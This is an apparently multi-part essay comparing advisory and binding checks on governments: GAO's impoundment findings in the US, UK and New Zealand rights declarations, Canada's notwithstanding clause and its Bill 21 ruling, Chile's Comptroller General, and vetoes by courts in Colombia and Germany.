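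Late on 30 September Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline for about $56 million in housing grants. She wrote that she could not yet grant or deny the broader relief the groups wanted, but she did not want them to lose the money by default (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). She heard arguments in late November and had not issued a final ruling by the end of the month. By then some agencies had already cut staff and opening hours because of the delay, according to the North Carolina Housing Coalition, cited in Public Radio East's *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (2026).

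### The administration's legal case

The administration argues that the Act allows pocket rescissions because it does not expressly forbid them. The text gives this some support, since Congress barred deferrals from running past the end of the fiscal year but set no such limit on rescission proposals. GAO responds that the administration must release the money unless Congress cancels it, and so cannot let it expire. I think GAO has the better argument on the Act's purpose. Congress passed the Act to stop presidents from cancelling money alone, but on the administration's reading, a president could cancel any appropriation that expires in September by waiting until late in the fiscal year to propose its rescission.

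Devin O'Connor of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, makes a separate objection in Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*. The Act requires the president to notify Congress as soon as he plans not to use all the money, so holding it back for months and sending the message in the last week would break the law even if the late message were valid.

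The administration also argued in 2025 that private lawsuits interfere with a process that the Act leaves to the president and Congress. The Department of Justice's *Reply in Support of Application for Partial Stay of the Injunction* (2025) makes this argument first. Trump also regards the 1974 Act itself as unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that claim or directly on pocket rescissions.

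Vought is right that GAO's opinions do not bind the executive, and GAO's defenders do not dispute this. His charge of bias is weaker, because GAO has ruled against administrations of both parties. It found in 2020 that Trump had illegally withheld military aid from Ukraine, then in 2021 cleared President Joe Biden's pause in building the border wall. But it also found in 2014 that the Obama administration had broken spending law when it exchanged Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, and in 2015 that Obama's Environmental Protection Agency had used public money for covert propaganda.

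### Why the Comptroller General has no executive power

Congress once gave the Comptroller General a power close to commanding the president. A 1985 law, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, set annual deficit limits that fell over time. If the expected deficit was too large, the president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office calculated the cuts each programme would need. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures and sent his own to the president, who had to order exactly those cuts. They took effect unless Congress found other savings first.

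In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that deciding what a law requires and ordering others to carry it out is executive work, and that the Comptroller General was doing both. But Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. Burger concluded that letting him execute the law would, in effect, let Congress execute it.

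Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the danger imaginary. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to remove a Comptroller General against the president's wishes, and it had never removed one. Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, would have struck down the removal power and kept the budget law. That would have solved the problem, because the constitution allowed an official to calculate cuts that bound the president as long as Congress could not dismiss that official.

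The ruling did not settle whether the Comptroller General may sue over withheld money. Critics of that power can also cite *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that election commissioners appointed by Congress could not bring lawsuits to enforce the law. Supporters can reply that the president appoints the Comptroller General, and that a lawsuit leaves the decision to a judge. The power to sue is much less than the 1985 law granted, since that law made the Comptroller General's own figures final.

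If courts accepted both arguments against enforcement, nobody could sue to enforce the Act. Private groups would be barred because Congress gave that job to the Comptroller General, and the Comptroller General would be barred because the job belongs to the executive branch. A judge who saw this might well reject one of the arguments, but GAO cannot be sure which.

### Why GAO has not sued

The legal uncertainty is one reason for GAO to be cautious about suing. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because GAO had not shown the kind of injury that gives a party the right to sue, and GAO did not appeal. Losing an impoundment case could do more damage, because GAO could no longer credibly threaten to sue in later disputes.

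Timing ruled out a lawsuit in the most obvious cases. After reporting the September 2026 withholding, GAO would have had to wait 25 days of congressional session before suing, but the money was one day from expiring when GAO published its letter. Timing cannot explain why GAO did not sue over other violations, where the money was available for longer. For those, GAO could point to the states and grant recipients already suing, who had lost money themselves and so could more easily show an injury.

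Congress has also given GAO little encouragement to sue. In 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half and restricting its power to sue over impoundments. The final law kept the budget roughly level, but a Comptroller General would have had to sue while the House majority was threatening the office's funding. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To 'Ram Through' His Ally* (2026) noted that GAO still had not sued despite some support in both parties.

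### Recommendations that agencies do follow

GAO appears to have far more success with its usual work. By its own count, agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. Most of these are for improving a computer system, collecting better data or tightening checks on payments, and the agency has often agreed to them before GAO publishes the report. An agency head gives up little by accepting them, whereas accepting an impoundment finding would mean reversing one of the president's main policies. Ombudsmen can likewise have a high acceptance rate overall and still lose when they recommend expensive remedies.

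GAO also has a stronger power over federal contracts. Under a 1984 law, when a company promptly protests a contract award to GAO, the contract is normally paused until GAO decides, which it must do within 100 days. The contracting agency can override the pause for urgent reasons, and GAO's decision is only a recommendation. The Reagan administration at first told agencies to ignore the pause on constitutional grounds, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 1986.

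In recent years about half of these protests have brought the company some relief, often because the agency corrected the problem before GAO ruled. Agencies have almost always followed GAO's recommendations. Contract disputes matter much less to a president than impoundments do, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the pause. It does show a design that *Bowsher* has not ruled out, in which the law delays an act while an adviser reviews it, and the executive still makes the final decision. A similar rule for withheld funds would stop them from expiring while GAO and Congress considered them.

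### What the findings achieved

The findings did not stop the administration from repeating the conduct. Trump used the pocket rescission weeks after GAO had publicly explained that it was illegal, and again a year later. Some findings also came late. GAO found only in the autumn of 2026 that the health department had illegally withheld $78 million for healthcare research in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*.

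The findings may have helped people who were suing, but their effect is difficult to isolate. In May 2025 GAO found that the Transportation Department had illegally suspended a programme to build electric vehicle chargers. GAO's reasoning supported the case of a group of states, but they had already sued about two weeks earlier. In June a judge ordered the department to release money to 14 of them, and in August the department reopened the programme. In 2026 the housing groups sued on the day of GAO's letter, so they must have prepared their 47-page complaint beforehand. Cobb's order to preserve their grants covered about 7% of the package and stopped the deadline, which GAO's finding could not do.

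The findings helped opponents in Congress explain the problem but not solve it. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* reported that Democrats failed to get a ban on pocket rescissions into the latest funding package. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, sponsored a bill that would require the budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires. That would restore the original default, because a 45-day hold would normally end well before the money expired.

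Some Republicans also objected. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the 2026 move a clear violation of the law. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) describes the programmes as wasteful and criticises the president for cancelling them alone, but puts most of the blame on Congress for never closing the gap. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, agreed with some of the cuts and expected the courts to settle the legality of the method. His position suggests why GAO's findings had so little force. Much of the majority liked the result, so defending Congress as an institution meant opposing a policy they wanted.

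### The contested nomination

Comptroller General Gene Dodaro retired at the end of 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has led GAO since then as acting head. The law provides for a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates to the president, but the commission never met. In November 2026, shortly after the Democrats won control of Congress starting in January, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy at the budget office.

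At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland promised not to be a "lackey" for anybody and distanced himself from Vought's view that GAO should not exist. He acknowledged that he had not read GAO's reports on impoundment, to avoid prejudging them. In written answers, he suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify the president's power to withhold money. The Comptroller General's task is to reach a finding before either of them acts, so this position would be more reasonable for a judge.

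A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO by eight votes to seven on 1 December, with every Democrat opposed. The day before, 540 former GAO employees had urged senators to restart the selection. They warned that if one party came to see GAO's leadership as partisan, it could easily dismiss even the strongest evidence, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, had refused to let the Senate confirm Ueland as part of a group of nominees, so Ueland would need a separate vote.

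The Supreme Court's order makes the nomination more important. If private groups cannot sue, as the justices provisionally thought, enforcement of the Act depends on whoever holds this office. GAO had about two dozen open inquiries into the administration's spending, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*. A Comptroller General who disagreed with the earlier findings could drop the inquiries, decline to sue and publish opinions that support the president, without any change in the law. The nominee's term would run until about 2041.

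## Rulings that elected bodies can override

GAO's findings did not themselves release withheld money. Several democracies give a guardian's rulings more legal weight but still let elected politicians make the final decision. Courts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand can formally declare that a statute breaches human rights, though the statute stays in force. Canadian courts can strike down a law, but the legislature can restore most such laws for five years at a time, or protect them in advance. In Chile, the Comptroller General, who heads the national audit office, checks government decrees before they take effect, but the president can put some of them into effect despite an objection.

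| Finding | If nobody acts afterwards | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| UK declaration of incompatibility | The statute stays in force | Parliament, or a minister with Parliament's approval |
| New Zealand declaration of inconsistency | The statute stays in force, and the government breaks its duty to respond | Parliament |
| Canadian ruling that a law breaches an overridable right | The law has no effect | The legislature, by simple majority, for five years |
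| Chilean objection that a decree is illegal | The decree does not take effect | The president, with the signatures of all ministers |
| Chilean objection that a decree is unconstitutional | The decree does not take effect | The Constitutional Court, if the president refers the dispute |

### Declarations of incompatibility in the United Kingdom

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must try to read every statute in a way that fits the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty between 46 countries. If no such reading is possible, a higher court may make a declaration of incompatibility, which notifies Parliament of the breach. The declaration does not bind the parties to the case, so the person who wins one gets nothing from it directly. Neither the government nor Parliament has a legal duty to respond. A government that wants to correct the law can propose an ordinary bill or use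 a remedial order, a faster procedure in which a minister amends the statute with Parliament's approval.

In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, declared that holding foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The men stayed in detention, and in March 2005 Parliament replaced the detention power with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and could also apply to British citizens. A court with a veto could have ended the detention in December.

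According to the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025), courts made 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025. Higher courts overturned 13, and Parliament had already amended the law in five other cases. The remaining 45 called for a response. By 31 July 2025 the UK had addressed 28 of these (62%), 11 by remedial order, 16 by other legislation and one by a mixture of measures. Excluding four still open to appeal raises the rate to 68%.

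These averages combine two very different periods. The UK has addressed all 28 declarations made up to February 2020 that stood and called for a change, and none of the 17 surviving declarations made since May 2021. This may mean that governments have become less willing to comply, but the newer group is small and recent. Its 17 declarations come from only seven cases, and nine concern a single statute about the conflict in Northern Ireland.

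Governments have often taken years to act, so an unresolved case is not necessarily a refusal. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2018 that restricting civil partnerships to same-sex couples was discriminatory, and opposite-sex couples could form them from the end of 2019. Correcting a rule that denied a bereavement benefit to unmarried parents took about four and a half years. Embassy workers who could not sue their employers waited eight years after the Court of Appeal's 2015 declaration, though an appeal to the Supreme Court took up more than two and a half of them. The oldest unresolved declaration, from May 2021, concerns a law that makes people prove they have a "disorder" before they can change their legal gender. In December 2025 the government had still promised only to consider how to respond.

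Delay matters more for some breaches than for others, because Parliament can pay arrears on a benefit but cannot give back time in detention. The order on bereaved parents, for example, reached back to the date of the Supreme Court's ruling. If a statute would harm people at a steady rate for 20 years after a court rules against it, correcting it after four and a half years prevents 15.5 years of harm, or about 78% of the total.

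A declaration can also count as "addressed" after only a small change. In 2007 a Scottish court declared that the ban on convicted prisoners voting breached the Convention. The ministry now counts this declaration as addressed because the government told prisons that people on temporary release could vote, a change it expected to affect about 100 prisoners. The statutory ban for British parliamentary elections is still in force.

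A mistaken declaration does less harm than a mistaken veto. Higher courts overturned 13 (22%) of the 59 declarations no longer open to appeal. In February 2024, for example, the High Court declared that a law limiting sentence reviews for people who had committed murder as children breached their rights. The law stayed in force, and the Court of Appeal overturned the declaration 13 months later. If every declaration had struck down the statute immediately, courts would have had to undo 13 of those decisions or suspend them during the appeals.

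British judges do more under the Act than issue declarations. When they can interpret a statute as compatible with Convention rights, their interpretation takes effect at once and stands unless Parliament passes a law to reverse it. In 2004, for example, the House of Lords interpreted housing protection for someone living with a tenant "as his or her wife or husband" to include same-sex partners.

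### One court with both powers

In Northern Ireland, an advisory and a binding power have both been used on the same statute, which is rare. Under Article 2 of the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement between the UK and the EU on Northern Ireland, the UK promised not to reduce certain rights there. Courts have held that they must disapply, or refuse to give effect to, a law that breaks this promise.

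In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast reviewed the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023, which offered conditional immunity from prosecution for crimes committed during the conflict. The court found that the immunity provisions breached both the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 2 of the Windsor Framework, so it declared them incompatible with the Convention and disapplied them. It found that parts of two other sections, on interim custody orders from the 1970s, breached only the Convention. For those it could only make a declaration, and they remained in force.

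The new government elected in July 2024 abandoned the appeal against the declarations and later proposed a remedial order, so publicity and politics eventually pushed toward the same result as the binding ruling. But the order was still only a proposal a year later. The disapplication had already removed the immunity, and the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal upheld it in September 2024. The UK Supreme Court heard a further appeal in October 2025 and had still not ruled that December.

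Lydia Lorenzo, a dual British and Spanish national, tried to bring employment claims against the Spanish embassy in London, and Spain claimed immunity under a 1978 statute. In January 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld a decision to set aside that immunity for her claims under EU law. The judges considered her other claims equally entitled to a hearing, but there they could only declare the statute incompatible with her right to a fair trial, so the immunity still barred those claims.

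### The European Court of Human Rights

A person who wins a declaration but no remedy can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Its judgments bind the UK under the Convention, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents all the member states, supervises how the government carries them out. A British government that ignores a declaration therefore risks losing the same dispute in Strasbourg, so it is hard to attribute the 28 responses to declarations alone.

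In some cases the European Court of Human Rights had clearly ruled first. In July 2002 it ruled against the UK on legal recognition of transgender people, and the government announced that it would change the law. The House of Lords declared in April 2003 that the law wrongly refused to recognise a transgender woman's marriage. This declaration added a domestic court's authority to a change that was already coming, which Parliament made by passing the Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

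But a binding judgment from Strasbourg does not guarantee quick change either. At the end of 2024 the UK had seven leading cases (those that raise a new or general problem) under supervision, and three had been pending for more than five years. One group, about investigations into killings in Northern Ireland, dates from 2001. On prisoner voting, Strasbourg ruled against the UK in 2005, two years before the Scottish declaration, and governments of both main parties resisted for over a decade. In 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. In 2018 the Committee of Ministers accepted the small change for prisoners on temporary release.

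The Strasbourg court probably makes a declaration of incompatibility harder to ignore but does not determine the outcome. The size of this effect cannot be measured from British data, because nearly every declaration could be followed by a case in that court. A better test would come if the UK left the Convention but kept declarations. The Conservatives and Reform UK have promised to leave. New Zealand already offers some evidence, since no international court can issue binding human rights judgments against it on an individual's complaint.

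### New Zealand's duty to respond

New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act 1990 forbids courts to strike down statutes. It did not mention declarations of inconsistency in 2015, when the High Court declared that a 2010 ban on voting by all sentenced prisoners was inconsistent with the right to vote. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2018, by three votes to two, that judges had the power to make such declarations. In 2020 Parliament gave the vote back to prisoners serving less than three years, restoring the pre-2010 rule. A later government introduced a bill in 2025 to bring back the full ban.

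So a declaration helped to produce a partial correction within five years, even without the European Court of Human Rights to back it, but the correction lasted only while the majority that supported it held power. Pressure from the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached its founding treaty with Māori, also contributed. In 2019 the Tribunal condemned the ban because it fell disproportionately on Māori.

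A 2022 amendment requires the government to respond, a version of comply or explain with deadlines. Once a declaration is final, the Attorney-General must report it to Parliament within six sitting days. The responsible minister then has six months to present the government's response.

In November 2022 the Supreme Court declared that a minimum voting age of 18 was inconsistent with the right of people aged 16 and 17 to be free from age discrimination. The same day, the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, promised a bill to lower the age, although changing it for general elections would have needed the votes of 75% of members of Parliament. Her successor dropped that plan and tried to lower the age only for local elections, but the next government withdrew the local bill in January 2024, and the voting age is still 18. A veto would have been awkward here, because judges who struck down the age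 limit would have had to choose another one.

### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, lets courts strike down laws that breach it. The provincial premiers who distrusted this power accepted the Charter in return for section 33, usually called the notwithstanding clause. The clause lets a legislature declare in a law that the law operates despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and expression, legal rights such as the right to counsel, and equality. It does not apply to other rights, including the right to vote and stand for office, or minority-language education.

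An override needs only a simple majority and expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. An election usually falls within those five years, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *What is the Notwithstanding Clause?* notes, so voters can reject a government that used the clause before the override is renewed. The time limit sometimes leads a legislature to reconsider. In 1988 Quebec used the clause to restore limits on English-language shop signs after the Supreme Court of Canada had struck down a similar law. When the five years ran out in 1993, the province replaced the limits with a milder rule that allowed other languages if French was more prominent.

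Canadian legislatures invoked the notwithstanding clause 26 times between 1982 and 2026. Most early uses came from Quebec, which at first applied it to all its laws in protest at the new constitution. Between 2002 and 2017 only one legislature used it. Since 2018 five provinces have used it a total of 12 times, mostly on prominent political issues.

Many of these recent laws invoked the clause before any court had ruled on them. A legislature that overrides a ruling has to tell the public that it is setting aside a court's finding. If it acts beforehand, there may be no finding to set aside, and the law takes effect straight away. The default is then the same as under an advisory guardian that has published nothing.

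Alberta used the clause this way in October 2025 to end a strike by 51,000 teachers. The government's majority passed the bill through all three stages of debate in six and a half hours (Canadian Press, *Alberta passes bill to use notwithstanding clause to end teacher strike*, 2025). The law also imposed the terms of a four-year labour agreement (Fluker, *Back to School Notwithstanding the Charter*, 2025), and the teachers returned to work.

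Ontario had tried the same thing with education workers in November 2022 but repealed its law after a public backlash, Campbell (2022) reported. The workers had walked out despite the law, and other unions were preparing to join them. Both governments could use the clause, but only in Ontario did enough people resist together. Fearon's model of protest describes the problem of getting enough people to do so.

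Legislatures have a respectable case for overriding courts in labour disputes. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1987 that the Charter did not protect a right to strike, then reversed itself in 2015. Peter Lougheed, the Alberta premier who did most to put the notwithstanding clause in the constitution, said in 1983 that he would use it if judges found such a right for hospital workers. A legislature that sides with the 1987 ruling is disagreeing with the court about what the Charter protects, which is different from admitting a breach and going ahead anyway. But Alberta's legislators had little chance to make that argument properly in a debate of six and a half hours.

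### Quebec's secularism law

Quebec's Bill 21, passed in June 2019, bans teachers, police officers, judges and some other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work. The legislature invoked the notwithstanding clause in the law itself and renewed its use in 2024. The next renewal is due in 2029. Opponents argued that the law discriminated particularly against Muslim women who wear headscarves.

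Canada's Supreme Court left most of Quebec's Bill 21 in force on 27 November 2026, in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*. The seven judges wrote four separate sets of reasons, but all agreed that the law could not require members of the provincial legislature to work with their faces uncovered. The court held that this requirement breached the right to stand for office and serve if elected. The notwithstanding clause, which lets legislatures override some Charter rights, does not cover that right, so Quebec's legislature cannot use it to restore the rule.

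Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a valid override needs no earlier court ruling and no justification, according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026). Two other judges agreed that only the formal requirements matter. Three thought there were also substantive limits, such as a bar on using the notwithstanding clause to extinguish a right permanently, and the seventh did not decide the question. Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's account of the votes, shows that the judges agreed on the result for Bill 21 but did not settle where those limits lie.

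The judges also split four to three over section 28 of the Charter, which guarantees its rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". The majority treated section 28 as a guide to interpreting other rights, so it could not defeat an override. Emmett Macfarlane, a political scientist, strongly disagrees. *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong* (Macfarlane, 2026) points out that an early draft made section 28 subject to the notwithstanding clause, and that the drafters removed those words after women's organisations lobbied them. That history is a strong argument for the dissenters. Much depends on which rights an override can reach, and judges end up deciding that even when elected politicians can override their rulings.

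The part of the ruling closest to an advisory power concerned declarations. Four judges held that a court may declare that a law breaches the Charter even if an override keeps the law in force. But the court issued no declaration. Three judges thought the court had no such power, and Justice Sheilah Martin, who thought it did, considered one unnecessary because she would have struck down the main provisions under section 28.

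It is therefore unclear whether lower courts must follow the four judges. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, argues that only one of them, Justice Nicholas Kasirer, had to answer the question, because the other three would have invalidated the law on other grounds. The court's own summary of its holdings lists the declarations that three judges, dissenting in part, would have made. Nine judges are due to hear a Saskatchewan case that depends on this point in March 2027. Six of them have already split evenly on it, so the other three will decide it.

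The Saskatchewan dispute is over a 2023 law that requires parental consent before schools use a new name or pronoun for a pupil under 16. The province's Court of Appeal held that judges could still declare whether the law limits the pupils' rights, according to Langlois' *UR Pride case*. Mach (2026) reported in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that lawyers already expect the November ruling to encourage more such challenges. Before the ruling, Gulliver (2026) argued in *Something to Declare* that declarations could protect against populist uses of the notwithstanding clause.

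Chief Justice Wagner and the two judges who joined him objected that declarations would draw courts into abstract or advisory decisions. This is a sensible worry about courts, whose authority rests partly on deciding real disputes, but it would not apply to a separate body set up to advise. Such a guardian could publish a finding on the day a government introduced a law containing an override, and again before each renewal, without anybody having to sue. The English Montreal School Board's case took seven years and cost it more than 1 million Canadian dollars, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026).

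Such a finding is unlikely to change Quebec's position. The government that passed Bill 21 won a larger majority at the next election. The Parti Québécois won the 2026 election, weeks before the ruling, with a promise to extend the restrictions, according to The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law*. The school board's chair hopes to defeat the renewal in 2029, when the governing party, which lacks a majority, may need other parties' votes. But most Quebec voters do not wear the symbols that the law bans, and many like the law.

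### Chile's Comptroller General

Chilean ministries send their decrees to the Comptroller General's office, which normally has 15 days to check them and can take 15 more. No one has to complain or sue to start this review. The office registers lawful decrees and returns the others with its objections, and the ministry can then correct or withdraw them. The office exempts many routine decisions from this review and checks them afterwards, since checking them all beforehand would overwhelm it.

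If the Comptroller General considers a decree illegal, the president can override the objection with the signatures of every minister. The Comptroller General must then register the decree and send a copy to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The president cannot override an objection that a decree is unconstitutional, but he has ten days to take the dispute to the Constitutional Court, which decides it. He also cannot override an objection to spending above the limits in the constitution.

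Insisting is difficult because every minister must sign. A minister who signs shares responsibility for a decree that the Comptroller has called unlawful, and the Chamber can impeach her for it. One minister who refuses can stop the decree, unless the president replaces her. The executive holds this power, whereas in Canada and the UK the legislature holds the override. An executive override suits objections to decrees, since a legislature that dislikes the Comptroller's reading of a statute can amend the statute.

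Chile's older rules had also allowed the president to insist despite constitutional objections. Salvador Allende's government, which faced a hostile Congress from 1970 to 1973, insisted repeatedly to keep control of factories after the Comptroller General had found the takeovers unlawful. In August 1973 the Chamber of Deputies accused it of systematically disregarding the Comptroller General's findings. The opposition lacked the two-thirds of the Senate needed to remove the president, so reporting each decree to the Chamber had led only to stronger protests. The armed forces seized power three weeks later, and their regime's 1980 constitution removed insistence in constitutional cases. Since democracy returned in 1990, presidents have very rarely insisted even in the cases where they still can.

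The boundary between the two kinds of objection is a weakness in the design. Chile's constitution requires every public body to act within the law, so a lawyer can describe almost any illegal decree as unconstitutional. A Comptroller General who wants to prevent the president from insisting has a reason to call the decree unconstitutional. The Constitutional Court can correct him, but only if the president brings the case. Any system that lets a guardian warn about ordinary breaches and block serious ones will have this problem unless somebody else decides which kind has occurred.

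### The case for weak-form review

Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, popularised the distinction between weak-form and strong-form review. He argues that constitutions protect rights such as equality or free expression in very general words, and informed people who take those rights seriously still disagree about what they require in a particular case. A judge's reading may be better than the legislature's, or merely different. Weak-form review lets the legislature answer a ruling within months, while the court's reasons still force it to consider a right it might have overlooked.

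Stephen Gardbaum's *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (2013) groups Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom together because they separate judicial review from judicial supremacy. Courts decide what rights require, but an ordinary majority in the legislature can have the last word. Gardbaum also stresses review before a law passes. British ministers, for instance, must tell Parliament whether they consider their bill compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. He thinks the model can combine the strengths of courts, which notice harm to individuals, with those of legislatures, which answer to everybody affected.

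Letting elected bodies override rulings largely answers the counter-majoritarian difficulty, since a majority that really wants its law can keep it. It also limits the damage from false alarms. A legislature can reasonably decide for itself on questions such as New Zealand's voting age and Canada's right to strike.

### Objections to weak-form review

Richard Ekins, a law professor at Oxford, argues that this freedom is largely nominal in the UK. The Human Rights Act allows Parliament to conclude that a court has misunderstood a right. In practice, ministers and members of Parliament usually treat a declaration as proof of a breach and discuss only how to correct it. If they never consider whether the court was wrong, a declaration works like a slow veto, a power that Parliament chose not to give judges.

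The record up to 2020 fits this claim, as all 28 declarations that required a change led to one. However, compliance alone doesn't prove that Parliament deferred, because legislators may have agreed with the court. Many declarations concerned old statutes that no current politician wanted to defend. Strasbourg would also have put some of the same pressure on Parliament without any declaration. Parliament has sometimes chosen a response that judges would not have, as it did with control orders. Canada between 2002 and 2017 is better evidence for Ekins, because nearly all of its governments left their explicit right to override unused. Chile's presidents have also seldom insisted since 1990.

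Critics from the other direction fear that weak-form review fails when rights are most at risk. Majorities rarely oppress themselves, so the cases that matter most involve unpopular groups, and in those cases an ordinary majority can override the ruling. Prisoners in the UK and religious minorities in Quebec both lost in this way. In 2024, the British Parliament similarly passed an act declaring Rwanda a safe country for asylum seekers, five months after the Supreme Court had found that it was not. A new government abandoned the policy that summer.

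Both objections can be right, because they concern different kinds of law. Politicians are unlikely to override a ruling on an obscure rule about benefits, so that ruling works much like a veto. They may be almost certain to override a ruling against a policy on which the government won an election, which makes that ruling little more than a published opinion. The guardian's power therefore depends on how much the government cares about the law, which has little to do with how seriously the law breaches the constitution.

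Making overrides harder can narrow this gap. Until 1997, for example, Poland's legislature needed a two-thirds vote to set aside the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings on statutes. Banning pre-emptive overrides would still let the majority override a finding, but only after hearing it. Delaying an override until after the next election would give opponents time to organise, but it would also suspend lawful policies that cannot wait. None of these rules would have protected Quebec's teachers from a majority that had heard the arguments and kept winning elections.

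## Binding vetoes: what they stop and what they cost

Under strong-form review, a court's ruling stands unless judges later change their minds or the country amends its constitution. If Canada's constitution had no notwithstanding clause, for example, judges could have struck down Quebec's ban on religious symbols, and no ordinary majority could have brought it back. Courts in the United States, Germany and Colombia have this power. It can stop breaches that publicity would not, but it also lets a few unelected people defeat policies that most voters want.

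### What a veto adds to a finding

A veto can prevent harm that a warning would let continue, if the guardian reviews the act before it takes effect or suspends it during the case. A veto also does not require the public to mobilise. People who want to enforce a published finding face the coordination problem Fearon describes, but a single claimant with a lawyer can win a ruling. Officials must then drop the act as part of their ordinary work.

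A binding veto helps minorities most, since voters may be indifferent or hostile to them. In 1940 the US Supreme Court let a Pennsylvania school district expel two children who, as Jehovah's Witnesses, refused to salute the flag. Mobs attacked Witnesses in many towns in the following weeks. West Virginia made the salute compulsory in 1942, and the next year the Court reversed its 1940 decision and struck down that rule by six votes to three. Witnesses were far too few to decide an election, so a published finding in their favour would have had little chance of changing the state's policy. But a veto protects a minority only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. The constitution had protected the same freedoms in 1940, when eight of the nine justices sided with the school.

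### A third term in Colombia

Colombia's 1991 constitution originally allowed a president only one term. In 2005 the popular president Álvaro Uribe got the limit raised to two, as Boesten recounts, and he won again in 2006. His supporters then collected about four million signatures for a referendum on a third term, and in September 2009 Congress passed a law to hold it.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has to review such a law before the referendum, so nobody needed to sue. On 26 February 2010, about three months before the presidential election, it struck the law down by seven votes to two. JURIST's *Colombia constitutional court strikes down Uribe third term referendum law* (2010) reported that the judges found grave violations of democratic principles, including campaign donations far above the legal limit. Congress had also changed the question that citizens had signed. The citizens'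 version would have let someone stand again after serving two terms, which for Uribe meant waiting until 2014. The version Congress passed, which Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010) reproduces, applied to anyone who had been elected twice, so he could have stood in 2010.

The Court also objected to the substance of the proposal. Under a doctrine it developed in 2003, Congress and the voters may amend the constitution but may not replace it. Colombia's president helps choose senior judges, the chief prosecutor and the directors of the central bank, and their fixed terms are meant to prevent one president from choosing them all. The Court concluded that twelve years in office would defeat this arrangement. Uribe accepted the ruling the same day, and his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election.

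An advisory court would probably have failed here. Most Colombians approved of Uribe, so a finding that the campaign had broken the rules would have worked only if it had turned many of his supporters against him before the referendum.

The ruling is still harder to defend than the one in Senegal, which protected a vote that the president wanted to delay. The Colombian judges stopped voters from answering a question. The constitution lets the judges review amendments only for procedural errors, and they enlarged that power by deciding that replacing the constitution counted as one. Cruz Rodríguez argues in *Rigidez constitucional ¿flexible?* that the Court used the doctrine both to prevent the concentration of power and to defend its own position.

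### Sixty billion euros in Germany

Since 2009 the German constitution has contained a "debt brake" that limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. By the end of 2021 the government had not needed €60 billion of the emergency borrowing parliament had authorised. In February 2022 a new coalition moved this permission to borrow into a climate fund and backdated the change to 2021, so that it could spend the money in later years without counting it against the limit.

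The Federal Court of Audit, which could only advise, had told parliament that the plan was constitutionally doubtful, but the coalition went ahead. A group of 197 opposition members then took the law to the Federal Constitutional Court, which annulled it on 15 November 2023 (Federal Constitutional Court, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, 2023). The judges held that the coalition had not shown how the climate spending would help to overcome the pandemic, and that permission for emergency borrowing expires at the end of the year for which parliament grants it. Under the court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023), parliament must also adopt a supplementary budget before the year ends, so the law came too late.

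Two independent bodies had therefore questioned the same law, but only the court, which could annul it, changed the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because the court also heard both sides and gave much fuller reasons than the auditors. Still, this is one of the few cases in which advice and a veto concerned the same act.

The veto was expensive for people who had done nothing wrong. DW's *Germany's top court annuls move to repurpose COVID funding* (2023) reported that the ruling left the climate budget €60 billion short. Conventus Law put this at about two-thirds of the fund, which paid for things such as building renovation and electric car subsidies. The government froze new spending commitments across the budget and a month later ended the electric car subsidy with a day's notice. Households and companies had made plans under a law that parliament had passed and the court had not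 yet annulled.

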